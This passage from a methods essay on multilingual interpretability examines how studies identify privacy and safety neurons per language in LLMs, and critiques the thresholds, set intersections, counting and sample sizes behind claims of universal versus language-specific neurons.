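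A threshold lets the size of the set vary, but under Dong's rule, a single very strong neuron can shrink the set by excluding many others. If the top neuron scores 0.30 on a Spanish prompt, 30 neurons scoring 0.04 are all included. If the top neuron scores 0.50 on the French version, the threshold rises to 0.05 and all 30 are excluded, even though they still score 0.04.

Dong's sets differ little in size across languages. In LLaMA 3.1-8B they range from 2,081 neurons in Chinese to 2,166 in English, a difference of about 4%, and the other two models show similarly small gaps. The sizes are similar even though the models had learned the private data only in English. This could be because the model uses about as many privacy neurons in each language, or because many of the selected neurons help answer questions of any kind.

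The two approaches sometimes overlap. Dai and colleagues adjusted their frequency threshold in steps of five percentage points until they had an average of two to five neurons per fact, so their threshold was partly a way of reaching a chosen size. Wu and colleagues tallied votes for neurons from each text and kept those with the most votes. They chose how many to keep based on the size of the model, with 100 in a small version of BERT, 200 in the base version and 400 in the large one.

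### Do low-resource languages have fewer safety neurons?

*Who Transfers Safety?* reports that languages with more safety neurons have lower harmful-answer rates, and it presents the scarcity of these neurons as a main cause of weaker safety in languages other than English. But the overlap rates in its appendix suggest the opposite.

Let each top-3% list contain n neurons, and let r be the share of the harmless list that is also in the harmful list. Subtraction then leaves

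n − rn = (1 − r)n

safety neurons. For every 10,000 neurons, each list has 300. In English, Qwen3-8B has an overlap of 94.2%, so 5.8% of the 300 remain, or 17.4. In Bengali, the overlap is 90.8% and 27.6 remain, which is 59% more than in English.

| Language | Overlap in Qwen3-8B | Safety neurons per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 94.2% | 17.4 |
| Chinese | 93.8% | 18.6 |
| Korean | 92.5% | 22.5 |
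| Afrikaans | 92.1% | 23.7 |
| Thai | 91.8% | 24.6 |
| Nepali | 91.2% | 26.4 |
| Bengali | 90.8% | 27.6 |

The other two models show the same pattern, with the fewest safety neurons in English and the most in Bengali.

Both findings could be right if the lists differ in length. If the harmless lists are equally long, the English harmful list would need to be longer than the Bengali one by more than 10.2 neurons per 10,000, or 3.4% of a list. Taking the top 3% in every language should not produce even this small difference.

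A later filter could also explain the discrepancy. The method diagram shows causal verification as part of identifying safety neurons, but the formula contains only the subtraction. If the researchers discarded neurons that failed verification, the reported counts could be lower in Bengali than in English, provided the proportion surviving in Bengali was less than 63% of the proportion surviving in English.

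The reported share of trained parameters adds to the doubt about set sizes. To improve safety in other languages, the researchers trained only the English safety neurons, which they report as 0.53% of Qwen3-8B's parameters. But going by the overlap rate, that set contains only 0.174% of the attention neurons. Attention accounts for about 1.5 billion of the model's 8.2 billion parameters, so the set should hold only about 0.03% of the parameters. The full 3% list would hold about 0.55%, which is much closer to the reported figure. The researchers may have trained the list before subtraction, or the overlap rates may describe different lists. However, counting the full lists would not explain the reported shortage in Bengali, because those lists should be equally long in every language.

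The claim about neurons shared with English could be true even if the claim about totals is not. For example, Bengali could have more safety neurons than English and still share few with it.

A larger Bengali set could reflect noisier neuron scores rather than more neurons involved in refusing in Bengali. Noise would make the harmful and harmless lists overlap less by chance alone, so subtracting the harmless list from the harmful one would leave more neurons unrelated to safety. Researchers could check this by splitting the harmless prompts into two halves and comparing the top 3% of neurons from each. If the two lists overlap by only about 91% in Bengali, noise could account for most of what the subtraction leaves. Publishing the lengths of the harmful and harmless lists and of their intersection for each language would settle the question of the counts.

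## Intersecting and subtracting the sets

Once researchers have a set of components for each language, they intersect the sets to find the components all the languages share, then subtract those from each set. They usually call the remaining components "language-specific", though some may serve several languages and others may have little to do with sensitive content.

### Definitions

As before, P_ℓ is the set of components selected for language ℓ. The universal set contains the components selected in every language tested:

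P_uni = ⋂ P_ℓ, over all languages ℓ.

The remainder of a language is its own set without the universal components:

R_ℓ = P_ℓ \ P_uni.

The exclusive set is stricter, because it leaves out every component that any other language also selected:

E_ℓ = P_ℓ \ ⋃ P_m, over all languages m other than ℓ.

The partly shared components are those selected in at least two languages but not in all. They are what is left of the remainders after the exclusive sets come out:

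S = ⋃ R_ℓ \ ⋃ E_ℓ, with both unions over all languages.

Suppose three languages have the sets A = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, B = {1, 2, 3, 6, 7} and C = {1, 2, 4, 6, 8}.

| Component | Selected in | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | A, B, C | Universal |
| 3 | A, B | Partly shared |
| 4 | A, C | Partly shared |
| 6 | B, C | Partly shared |
| 5 | A | Exclusive to A |
| 7 | B | Exclusive to B |
| 8 | C | Exclusive to C |

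The remainder of A is {3, 4, 5}, but only component 5 is exclusive to A. The three remainders have nine entries in total but only six different components, because 3, 4 and 6 each appear twice.

With two languages, the remainder and the exclusive set are the same, since a component of A that isn't universal must be missing from B. They can differ with three or more languages. Adding a language can only shrink the universal set, so each existing language's remainder can only grow, while its exclusive set can only shrink.

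### "Specific" neurons that several languages may share

Dong and colleagues describe their language-specific privacy neurons as "unique to each language after removing the intersection". But the formula in their appendix, P_ℓ \ P_uni, gives the remainder, so component 3 in the example above would count as specific to A and also to B.

*The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for neurons that help a model process a language in general. It describes "language-exclusive" neurons as "activated only for one language", but again defines them as the remainder. It divides the size of the universal set by the average size of the remainders to measure how much a model shares between languages.

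In the example, that ratio is 2/3, or 0.67. With only A and B, it would be 3/2, or 1.5, although nothing about the model has changed. With truly exclusive sets in the denominator, the three languages would give 2/1, or 2. Chen, Zhao and colleagues use the same six languages for every model, so they can compare models, but their ratios are not comparable with those from a study of three or ten languages.

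For privacy neurons, Dong and colleagues publish these counts:

| | LLaMA 3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA 3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 1,754 | 1,572 | 1,439 |
| Remainder, English | 412 | 347 | 324 |
| Remainder, Chinese | 327 | 306 | 309 |
| Remainder, Spanish | 365 | 338 | 311 |
| Remainder, German | 363 | 313 | 294 |
| Remainder, Japanese | 375 | 292 | 276 |
| Remainder, French | 369 | 365 | 295 |
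| Sum of the remainders | 2,211 | 1,961 | 1,809 |

The universal neurons make up 81% or 82% of the English set in all three models. These numbers don't show how many of the other neurons are exclusive. A neuron in a remainder can appear in at most five of the six sets, because a neuron in all six would be universal. The 2,211 entries for LLaMA 3.1-8B could therefore be 2,211 different neurons, all exclusive, or as few as 443 (2,211 / 5, rounded up), none of them exclusive.

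The difference hardly matters for the defence that Dong and colleagues propose, because switching off the universal neurons and the Spanish remainder switches off the whole Spanish set, however it is divided. It does matter for anyone who wants to change the model's behaviour in Spanish without affecting French, and for any claim that the model has separate components for each language.

### The reported share of all neurons

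The counts for LLaMA 3.1-8B showed that the 2.7% to 4.5% of all neurons Dong and colleagues report is too high to be a share of the feed-forward neurons, though it could be a share of the blocks' output coordinates. The other two models allow a further check. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 × 18,944 = 530,432 feed-forward neurons, and LLaMA 3.2-3B has 28 × 8,192 = 229,376.

The second column below assumes that no two remainders overlap, so it gives the largest possible number of different privacy neurons.

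| Model | Different privacy neurons, at most | Share of feed-forward neurons | Share of the blocks' output coordinates | All six sets added up, as a share of feed-forward neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 3,965 | 0.9% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,533 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 2.1% |
| LLaMA 3.2-3B | 3,248 | 1.4% | 3.8% | 4.6% |

The other two models fit the same pattern, but even the largest share of output coordinates, 3.8%, falls short of 4.5%.

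Dong and colleagues may instead have added up the sizes of the six language-wise sets, which would count each universal neuron six times. That gives 2.8% and 4.6% for the two Llama models, very close to the ends of the reported range, but 2.1% for Qwen, which is outside it. No single way of counting reproduces the range exactly. If they did count neurons repeatedly, the true share is at most 1.4%, which would support their point that the method affects only a small part of the model.

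### Intersecting all languages

Xie and colleagues intersect the safety sets of six languages (English, Chinese, Italian, Korean, Thai and Bengali) and call the result the safety kernel. They chose this over anchoring the search to English, so no language has a special role.

Intersection is strict because a component missing from even one language-wise set is excluded, so the universal set can never be larger than the smallest of those sets. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the intersection step for facts in 2023, found that attribution scores differ too much between languages for one threshold to work for all of them. They adjusted the threshold for each language before intersecting.

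Unlike Dong and colleagues, Xie and colleagues also report the size of the union, meaning all coordinates selected in at least one language. The union's size limits how many coordinates can be exclusive to one language. In Llama-3.1-8B, each language's set holds 0.55% of the coordinates analysed, the universal set 0.15% and the union 0.92%. Subtracting the universal set leaves 0.40% for each of the six languages, which adds up to 2.40%. Together these remainders cover only 0.92 − 0.15 = 0.77% of the coordinates, so each coordinate in them appears in about three languages on average.

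Let E be the share of coordinates that are exclusive to some language. The other 0.77 − E appear in at most five remainders each, so

E + 5 × (0.77 − E) ≥ 2.40, which gives E ≤ 0.36.

Exclusive coordinates thus account for at most 0.36 of the 2.40, or about 15% of an average remainder. In Qwen3-8B, where the universal set is smaller (0.12%) and the union larger (1.35%), the same calculation gives at most about a third. Most of what these remainders contain is therefore not unique to their languages. Privacy neurons could behave differently, but the size of their union alone would narrow the possible range of their exclusive share too.

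### Intersecting each language with English

*Who Transfers Safety?* intersects each language's safety neurons with only the English ones, so the set for Bengali is P_Bengali ∩ P_English and the set for Korean is P_Korean ∩ P_English. If A in the example were English, the intersection would be {1, 2, 3} for B and {1, 2, 4} for C.

The researchers avoid a single intersection across all languages because languages differ in tokenization, word formation and grammar. They picture English as a hub, with each language connected to it by its own neurons. The neurons that connect Vietnamese to the model's English safety behaviour may differ from those that connect Swahili, and intersecting all the languages at once would discard both.

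The pairwise form also has a practical advantage, because adding Nepali to the study leaves the Bengali set unchanged, whereas it could shrink a universal set. It suits the study's purpose of extending the model's English safety training to other languages. Readers can still recover the universal set by intersecting all the pairwise sets. In the example, {1, 2, 3} ∩ {1, 2, 4} gives {1, 2}.

This method cannot identify components that other languages share with each other but not with English. Component 6 serves B and C but not A, so it would be counted as specific to B and also as specific to C. The study calls the neurons left after this subtraction language-specific and suggests that they handle surface features of a language. These would include any neuron that helps the model refuse in both Bengali and Nepali but not in English. If such neurons are common, the results will overstate how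 central English is.

### Counting the languages

A more flexible rule calls a component shared if it appears in at least k of the n languages' sets. Setting k = n gives the universal set. Setting k = 2 gives every selected component that isn't exclusive to one language, which in the example is {1, 2, 3, 4, 6}.

Results from Xie and colleagues show how much the choice of k can matter. They recomputed the universal set six times, leaving out one language each time, and averaged the results over three models. The set grew by 17.6% without Bengali, by 4.0% without Italian and by 8.3% on average. The coordinates added each time are those selected in the other five languages but not in the one left out, so the six increases add up to the number selected in exactly five languages. Requiring five languages instead of six would therefore make the shared set about 50% larger (6 × 8.3%), and more than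 a third of the additions would be coordinates missing only in Bengali.

A lower k is more likely to keep a component that the scoring accidentally misses in one language. But there is no natural choice of k, and k doesn't show which languages are missing. Of two components with k = 5, one could be missing from Bengali and the other from English, a difference that would matter to someone trying to improve safety in Bengali.

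Wang and colleagues avoid choosing a k by sorting neurons into four classes, according to whether they are active in all languages, some, one or none. Their "specific" class is exclusive, since a neuron in it must be inactive in every other language. The proportion of partly shared neurons rose noticeably when they went from three languages to five, seven and nine. Some of that increase follows from the definition, because with more languages a neuron is less likely to be active in all of them, in exactly one or in none.

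Wang and colleagues classify a neuron separately for each example and then average the percentages, while Dong and colleagues combine the examples before comparing languages. Suppose a neuron is active only in Spanish on one prompt and only in French on the next. Wang's method would classify it as specific both times. But it is active in half of the prompts in each language, so it would count as universal under Dong's 40% rule in a study of only Spanish and French. Classifying by example shows that a neuron's role varies, but making a fixed list of neurons to switch off requires combining the examples first.

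### A graded score

All these methods first decide, for each language, whether a component is in or out. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, instead measure how evenly a neuron's activity is spread over the languages. They run the model on Wikipedia text, with 100 million tokens for each language, and record the probability pₖ that the neuron's activation is above zero in language k. Dividing each pₖ by their sum gives shares qₖ that add up to 1. The score is the entropy of those shares, called language activation probability entropy, or LAPE:

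LAPE = −(q₁ log q₁ + q₂ log q₂ + … + qₙ log qₙ).

A score of 0 means that the neuron is active in only one language. The maximum is log n, for a neuron that is equally active in all n. With three languages and natural logarithms:

| Activation probability in A, B, C | LAPE |
|---|---|
| 0.6, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.85 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.10 |

The neuron that serves A and B equally scores as more specific than the one that mainly serves A. Tang and colleagues accept this and use "language-specific" for neurons that prefer one or two languages. They keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, then assign each to every language in which its activation probability exceeds a threshold (0.515 in LLaMA-2 70B). *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025), which uses the same method, states that one neuron may belong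 to several languages.

Tang and colleagues found about 23,000 such neurons in LLaMA-2 70B, and their lists for seven languages have 34,527 entries in total. Each neuron is therefore on 1.5 lists on average, and at least half are on only one. They also report that about a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons overlap.

The formula would also work for privacy neurons, with pₖ as the share of private prompts on which a neuron counts. The neuron from the earlier example counts on 60% of the prompts in five languages and 45% in Japanese, so it narrowly misses the universal set under a 50% rule. Its entropy is 1.787, almost the maximum of 1.792 for six languages, so a graded score would show it as nearly universal whichever threshold the researchers chose.

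LAPE always labels the lowest-scoring 1% of neurons "language-specific", even in a model that has hardly any such neurons. The cutoff also varies between papers, and *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement* takes the lowest 5%. Like any activation score, LAPE does not measure whether a neuron affects the answer. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) addresses this problem for facts by ranking neurons on a single language-agnostic attribution score, which also makes a separate intersection unnecessary.

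Later versions try to separate neurons for one language from neurons for several. Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, count the languages in which a neuron's activation probability exceeds a threshold. They call the neuron specific if it does so in only one language, general if it does so in all of them, and "language-related" if it falls in between. In a model trained for mathematics, switching off a language's specific and related neurons together hurt the model more than switching off the specific ones alone. This is partly because the combined set is larger, but it suggests that a language also depends on partly shared neurons.

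*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to sparse-autoencoder features in Llama 3.2 1B. It assigns a feature to every language in which the feature is active at least half as often as in its top language. Of about two million features, 540 were assigned to just one language. These language-specific features lay mostly in the middle and late layers, as did features shared by two to eight of the fifteen languages. Features shared by nine to fifteen lay mostly in the early and middle layers. "Partly shared" can therefore cover rather different components, so counting the features shared by each number of languages is more informative than giving one total.

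*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the full distributions of a neuron's activations in each pair of languages, instead of testing whether activation is above zero. It scores their overlap from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). It then divides the languages into the two groups that overlap least, and the smaller group becomes the neuron's language set.

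The change matters most for English. In Llama-3.1-8B, some neurons have a distinctive range of negative activations on English text, but LAPE treats negative activations as inactive. Disabling the English neurons found with LAPE did not measurably damage the model's English, while disabling those found with the new method damaged it greatly. Of the Chinese neurons, 93.3% also served at least one other language, and well over half served only Chinese and Japanese.

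Whether a component looks exclusive to Chinese can depend on whether the study includes Japanese. Dong and colleagues tested both languages, while Xie and colleagues selected neurons in Chinese but not in Japanese. A neuron that serves only Chinese and Japanese would therefore appear exclusive to Chinese in Xie's data and partly shared in Dong's.

### A Chinese privacy neuron, or just a Chinese neuron?

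Even a neuron that is truly exclusive to one language may not be specific to private data. To answer a private question in Chinese, a model has to understand Chinese and often write it. A neuron that helps with either could raise the probability of the private answer in Chinese and have no effect in the other languages. The procedure would then list it as a privacy neuron exclusive to Chinese.

Switching it off would not expose the mistake, because leakage in Chinese would fall as the model got worse at Chinese in general. When Tang and colleagues switched off the Chinese neurons in LLaMA-2 70B and asked it to describe the view from Mount Everest, it replied in a mixture of traditional Chinese characters and English. GPT-4's average rating of its Chinese answers fell from 4.30 to 2.46 out of 10. A model this impaired would probably also reveal fewer job titles in Chinese.

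Dong's frequency threshold probably filters out neurons that only help to write Chinese, because they would matter mainly for jobs, which make up too few of the prompts to pass. But a neuron that helps the model read a Chinese question could matter for all three kinds of prompts and would pass easily.

The sizes of the remainders offer a little evidence that they are not mainly language neurons. Tang and colleagues found far fewer neurons for English (836) than for any other language in LLaMA-2 70B. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) applied LAPE to 21 languages and reports more specialisation in those with non-Latin scripts. If the remainders were mostly language neurons, English should have the smallest and Chinese one of the largest. In LLaMA 3.1-8B it is the other way round, with 412 for English and 327 for Chinese. But the models had learned the private data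 in English, which could enlarge the English remainder, and LAPE seems to miss many English neurons.

A direct test is to find the language neurons on neutral text and see which of the exclusive neurons are among them. If N_ℓ is the set of neurons selected on neutral text in language ℓ, the exclusive set splits into two parts:

- E_ℓ ∩ N_ℓ, which may simply serve the language
- E_ℓ \ N_ℓ, which are better candidates for handling private data in that language.

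*Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) uses almost the same method for culture. It finds language neurons by applying LAPE to Wikipedia text, and culture neurons by applying a matching entropy score to texts about different cultures. It calls a neuron "pure" if it appears only on the culture list and "compound" if it appears on both lists. The same labels would suit privacy neurons. A compound neuron could have two functions, so it is better to mark it than to delete it.

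Some overlap between the lists will arise by chance, and the amount depends on how the neurons are distributed across layers. Suppose Chinese has 100 exclusive privacy neurons and 1,000 language neurons. If both kinds were spread evenly over LLaMA 3.1-8B's 458,752 feed-forward neurons, the expected overlap would be about 0.2 neurons. If all of them were in the final layer, which has 14,336 neurons, the expected overlap would be about 7. Privacy neurons and language neurons both tend to cluster in late layers, so researchers should calculate the expected overlap layer by layer.

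Using Wikipedia as the neutral text might miss neurons that help answer a Chinese question. Harmless questions in the same format would catch them. Ideally, researchers would also use the same score on both kinds of text, because LAPE measures how often a neuron is active, while Dong's score measures its effect on an answer.

*LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) uses another subtraction to find language-specific features in sparse autoencoders. It takes the features active on every one of 100 sentences in a language and removes those that are equally consistent on random strings of tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, this removes nearly all the features, typically leaving fewer than five per language. Most features that respond reliably to Chinese text are therefore not specific to Chinese. Removing the directions of a language's top two features in each layer made the model worse at predicting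 text in that language and hardly affected others. English was again the exception, with almost no effect in most layers, so an English privacy neuron is the hardest to check this way.

This test is less necessary for the refusal studies, because *Who Transfers Safety?* and Xie and colleagues already use harmless requests in the same language as a contrast. The neurons left after this contrast may still include some that produce typical Korean words of refusal. Those neurons belong to safety behaviour in Korean, even if they play no part in recognising harm.

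### Reporting every class

A study that has the language-wise sets can report all of this with almost no extra work. The procedure below counts how many of the sets contain each component and classifies the component as universal, partly shared, exclusive or not selected. It also marks components that may only process a language in general, rather than sensitive content. For the example at the start, it would report two universal components, three partly shared and three exclusive.

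```
input:
  L      the languages tested
  P[l]   components selected on sensitive content in language l,
         minus those selected on comparison texts in l
  N[l]   components selected on neutral text in language l

for each component c in the model:
  langs = all l in L with c in P[l]
  k     = number of languages in langs

  if k = 0:              class[c] = "not selected"
  else if k = size(L):   class[c] = "universal"
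  else if k = 1:         class[c] = "exclusive"
  else:                  class[c] = "partly shared"

  languages[c] = langs
  compound[c]  = all l in langs with c in N[l]

report:
  the number of components for each k from 0 to size(L)
  the number for each combination of languages
  the exclusive components of each language,
    with and without those marked as compound
```

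## How the split depends on dataset coverage

Sorting components into classes is only as accurate as the selection of components in each language. Any selection procedure misses some components involved with sensitive content and selects some that are not. How often it makes these errors depends on the dataset's coverage, meaning which languages, which kinds of sensitive content and how many examples it contains. When researchers intersect and subtract the sets selected for each language, both errors tend to make a model's languages look more separate than they are.

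### Missed components look language-specific

The detection rate r is the probability that the procedure selects a component in a language where it is involved. A truly universal component enters the universal set only if the procedure detects it in all n languages. If misses are independent across languages, this happens with probability rⁿ.

Suppose a model has 2,000 universal components and none that serve only some languages. With a detection rate of 0.9, each language-wise set contains 1,800 of them. With six languages, the intersection contains 2,000 × 0.9⁶, or about 1,063. Subtracting it from each set leaves about 737 components, all of them universal. Calling these remainders language-specific would misclassify 41% of each language's set.

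The exclusive sets stay almost empty. A universal component looks exclusive to Spanish only if the procedure detects it in Spanish and misses it in the other five languages. This has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1⁵, so the expected number is 0.02 out of 2,000 components. With only two languages, each exclusive set would be expected to contain 180 universal components.

| Detection rate | Language-wise set | Universal set | Remainder | Exclusive set |
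|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1,980 | 1,883 | 97 | under 1 |
| 0.95 | 1,900 | 1,470 | 430 | under 1 |
| 0.90 | 1,800 | 1,063 | 737 | under 1 |
| 0.80 | 1,600 | 524 | 1,076 | under 1 |

Misses like these could explain all the language-specific neurons that Dong and colleagues report. If a model had only universal neurons, those detected in every language would make up rⁿ⁻¹ of each language's set, where r is the detection rate and n is the number of languages. In LLaMA 3.1-8B, the neurons identified as universal make up 82.6% of the average set, the share that a detection rate of 96.3% would produce with six languages. The same calculation also gives 96.3% for the other two models.

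Real language-specific neurons could produce the same counts, so this does not show that the remainders are errors. The number of distinct neurons across the six language sets would help distinguish the two explanations. For LLaMA 3.1-8B, that number would be about 2,205 if misses explain the remainders entirely and 3,965 if every neuron in a remainder is exclusive to one language.

Researchers can also estimate the detection rate directly by splitting the Spanish prompts into two random halves and selecting a set of neurons from each. If false positives are rare, the share of one set that reappears in the other is roughly the detection rate for half the data, and the rate for all the data should be higher. In LLaMA 3.1-8B, the remainders average 17% of each language-wise set. Misses would account for all of that at a detection rate of 96%, with none left to attribute to language-specific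 neurons, but for only about 5% of each set at 99%.

The formula somewhat underestimates the universal set, because a weak component is easy to miss in every language. Suppose the procedure always detects 1,000 of the 2,000 components and detects the others 80% of the time. The average detection rate is still 90%, but the universal set grows from 1,063 to 1,262 and the remainders shrink to 538 each.

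### False positives look exclusive

Suppose the same model also has 450,000 neurons unrelated to sensitive content, about as many as there are in the feed-forward blocks of LLaMA 3.1-8B. If the procedure wrongly selects a random 0.1% of them in each language, every language-wise set gains 450 false members. The chance of wrongly selecting a given neuron in all six languages is 0.001⁶, so practically none reach the universal set. About 448 of the 450 are selected in no other language and end up in the exclusive set.

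| | In the model | Found with six languages |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | 2,000 | 1,063 |
| Partly shared | 0 | 944 |
| Exclusive to each language | 0 | 448 |

A stricter threshold lowers the false-positive rate but also the detection rate. If these fell to 0.01% and 0.8, respectively, each exclusive set would shrink to 45 neurons and the universal set to 524.

Partly shared components can also end up in the wrong class. If 1,000 components serve both Chinese and Japanese and the detection rate in each language is 0.9, 810 of them are detected in both. Another 90 are detected only in Chinese and 90 only in Japanese, so these 180 look exclusive to one language.

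Intersection removes false positives only when they differ between languages, so the universal set can include general-purpose neurons that help to answer any question. It can also lack universal neurons that were missed. The set's size alone does not reveal either error.

### Adding and dropping languages

The proportion of partly shared neurons rose when Wang and colleagues went from three languages to nine, but they describe the effect on neurons active in every language as slight. If a truly universal neuron had a 90% chance of being detected in each language, independently of the others, the share detected in every language would have fallen from 73% to 39%. In their data, neurons active in a few languages therefore seem likely to be active in the others too.

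The split depends on which languages a study includes as well as how many. Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, looked for safety neurons in a Qwen model that reads both images and text. The neurons overlapped by about 55 to 60% among French, Spanish and German, but by about 30 to 40% between Chinese and the Indo-European languages. Adding German to a study of French and Chinese would therefore probably remove more neurons from the set exclusive to French than from the set exclusive to Chinese.

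For some kinds of neuron, how closely two languages are related does not reliably predict how many neurons they share. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* lists 232 general language neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that serve only Chinese and Japanese, which are unrelated but share many written characters, compared with 129 that serve only French and Spanish, which are related.

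### Is the safety kernel independent of the languages chosen?

When Xie and colleagues left out one language at a time, the universal set, or safety kernel, grew by 4.0% (without Italian) to 17.6% (without Bengali). They conclude that the kernel is an "intrinsic, language-agnostic core" and does not depend on which languages they used.

The results support the narrower conclusion that no single language determines most of the kernel. If the five languages other than Bengali share 117.6 coordinates for every 100 in the kernel, then 17.6 of those 117.6, or 15%, are missing in Bengali. For Italian the figure is about 4%. The choice of languages therefore affects the result, and it matters most for Bengali, which has the highest harmful-answer rate of the six in both models with all six rates reported.

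Leaving out a language cannot shrink an intersection, so this test could not have shown the kernel losing members. The kernel would also have to stay the same when languages are *added* to be independent of the languages chosen. If each new language lacked 7.7% of the kernel, the average in this experiment, and the misses were independent, ten more languages would leave 45% of it, or 20% if each lacked as much as Bengali does.

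The losses might well be smaller, because different languages could lack the same weak coordinates. Researchers could get some indication from the six existing sets by computing the intersection for all 15 pairs of languages, all 20 groups of three and so on, then plotting the average size against the number of languages. A curve that levels off would suggest that adding more languages would leave a core intact. If each added language removes about the same proportion, the kernel would probably keep shrinking.

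The language-wise sets must contain many coordinates outside the universal core, such as partly shared ones, weakly involved ones or false positives. Dropping a language enlarges the kernel by 8.3% on average. If the sets contained only universal coordinates, and detection occasionally missed some, this increase would imply a detection rate of about 92%, and the kernel would make up roughly two thirds of each set. It makes up only 27% in Llama-3.1-8B and 21% in Qwen3-8B. For the privacy neurons, by contrast, a single detection rate could account for all the counts.

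The 15% missing in Bengali could reflect noisy scores or a real difference in how the model refuses. Splitting the Bengali prompts into halves would also help distinguish these explanations. If the two halves agree on only about 85% of their coordinates, noise is enough to explain the gap. If they agree on 98%, part of what the other five languages share probably has a much smaller role in Bengali.

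Safety training confined to the kernel also reduced harmful answers in languages that were not used to find the kernel. This is evidence that the training's effect transfers to those languages, but it does not show that the same coordinates would meet the selection criteria in them.

### Kinds of sensitive content

Some MPII texts contain postal addresses and personal websites, but Dong and colleagues did not label or use them because they are sparse. "Privacy-universal" therefore means universal across six languages for jobs, email addresses and phone numbers.

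Adding the missing kinds of data could remove neurons from the set. If the prompts ask about three kinds of data equally often, a neuron that matters only for email addresses and phone numbers matters in two thirds of the prompts and passes the frequency threshold. If they ask about five kinds equally often, the same neuron matters in only 40% of the prompts and fails under either version of the rule, even though the model hasn't changed. Selecting a separate set of neurons for each kind of data avoids this.

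The kind of content can also change how much the languages seem to share. Shi and colleagues separated requests that are harmful mainly because of the image from those that are harmful mainly because of the text. Within a language, the safety neurons for the two kinds overlapped by about 70 to 80%. Between languages, the overlap was higher for harmful text than for harmful images. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that questions about capital cities produced more partly shared and exclusive neurons than their other tasks did, and far fewer that were active in all ten languages.

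Even new questions of the same general kind can change which neurons are selected. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, built ten datasets of harmful questions, each covering many categories of harm. One method they tested scores neurons by removing them, much as *Who Transfers Safety?* does. Using 200 questions per dataset, they found a Jaccard overlap (the number of neurons in all ten sets divided by the number in at least one) of between 0.48 and 0.62 across four models. After they excluded neurons that also scored highly on harmless questions, the overlap fell to between 0.14 and 0.19.

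These figures understate how well the sets agree, because a neuron must appear in all ten to count. If every dataset detected neurons from one common group at the same rate, an overlap of 0.14 to 0.19 would correspond to a rate of 82 to 85%. That is still low enough to matter, because at those rates six sets would have only 31 to 37% of the group in common, even if they were all in the same language.

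The equivalent figures for Xie and colleagues are lower. Across six languages, the kernel makes up 16% of the union in Llama-3.1-8B and 9% in Qwen3-8B. This may mean that the selection changes more with the language than with the questions, but the two studies scored different components in different ways.

Contrary to Li's result, *NeST* (2026) reports that safety neurons remained stable when the researchers switched to another harmful dataset. This was an easier test because it compared two datasets instead of ten and kept the harmless prompts the same. The study also found that repeating the selection with a different random seed mainly affected neurons close to the threshold. Some of the disagreement between datasets may likewise concern borderline neurons, but Li and colleagues found too little agreement to assume that.

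Their result also exposes a weakness of parallel prompts. If many of the harmful requests happen to mention chemistry, neurons that respond to chemistry could score highly in English, Korean and Bengali, because the prompts are translations of the same requests. Intersection does not remove these errors because they repeat across languages. Some neurons may therefore appear universal only with that particular list of requests.

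Researchers could divide the parallel prompts into halves A and B, then compare the neuron overlap between English A and Korean A with the overlap between English A and Korean B. If the second overlap is much smaller, part of the apparent sharing between languages comes from using the same requests in both. Li and colleagues also built datasets that each contain one category of harm. Repeating the comparison with these would show whether some harms have more widely shared neurons than others.

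### How many examples are enough?

Wong and colleagues found that their sets of language-specific features in Llama 3.1 8B stabilised at around 100 sentences per language. The number of features was also stable for any threshold that required a feature to be active in at least 80% of the sentences.

One hundred examples may not be enough for sensitive content. A feature for Polish can activate on any Polish sentence, but a neuron for private data may matter for only some people or some kinds of detail. Its frequency can then be close to the threshold, where small samples are unreliable.

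A neuron that truly matters in 45% of private prompts in each of six languages is universal under the 40% rule. With 100 prompts per language, it has about an 82% chance of passing in any one language, because sampling error can push its observed frequency to 40% or below. If the samples are independent, its chance of passing in all six is only 30%. With 1,000 prompts per language, that chance rises to more than 99%. Parallel prompts would probably make the results agree more often across languages, but an unlucky sample could then exclude the neuron from every language at once.

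Wang and colleagues found that almost no neuron kept its class across every example. Their dataset of capital cities has 348 items. By the same arithmetic, a neuron with an independent 99% chance of keeping its class on each item would have only a 3% chance of keeping it on all 348. A neuron can therefore fail this test and still keep its class on almost every item.

Reporting how often each neuron falls into its most common class would be more informative. A neuron active in all ten languages on 95% of examples is a reasonable candidate for a fixed universal set, but one active in all ten on only 30% is not. Wang's published result does not distinguish these cases, though it does show that a single example is a poor basis for classifying a neuron and that a list of universal neurons should include frequencies.

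### Universal and exclusive claims need different evidence

To claim that a component is involved in all six languages, researchers need evidence from each one. Strong results in five cannot make up for a weak result in Bengali. Statisticians call a test with this requirement an intersection-union test. Roger Berger described it in 1982 for problems such as deciding whether a product meets all of several standards.

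The null hypothesis is that the component has no role in at least one of the languages. Researchers test each language separately and reject the null hypothesis only if every test is significant. The overall p-value is therefore the largest of the individual p-values. If a neuron has p-values of 0.001, 0.001, 0.002, 0.004, 0.01 and 0.20 in six languages, the overall p-value is 0.20 and the neuron does not qualify as universal.

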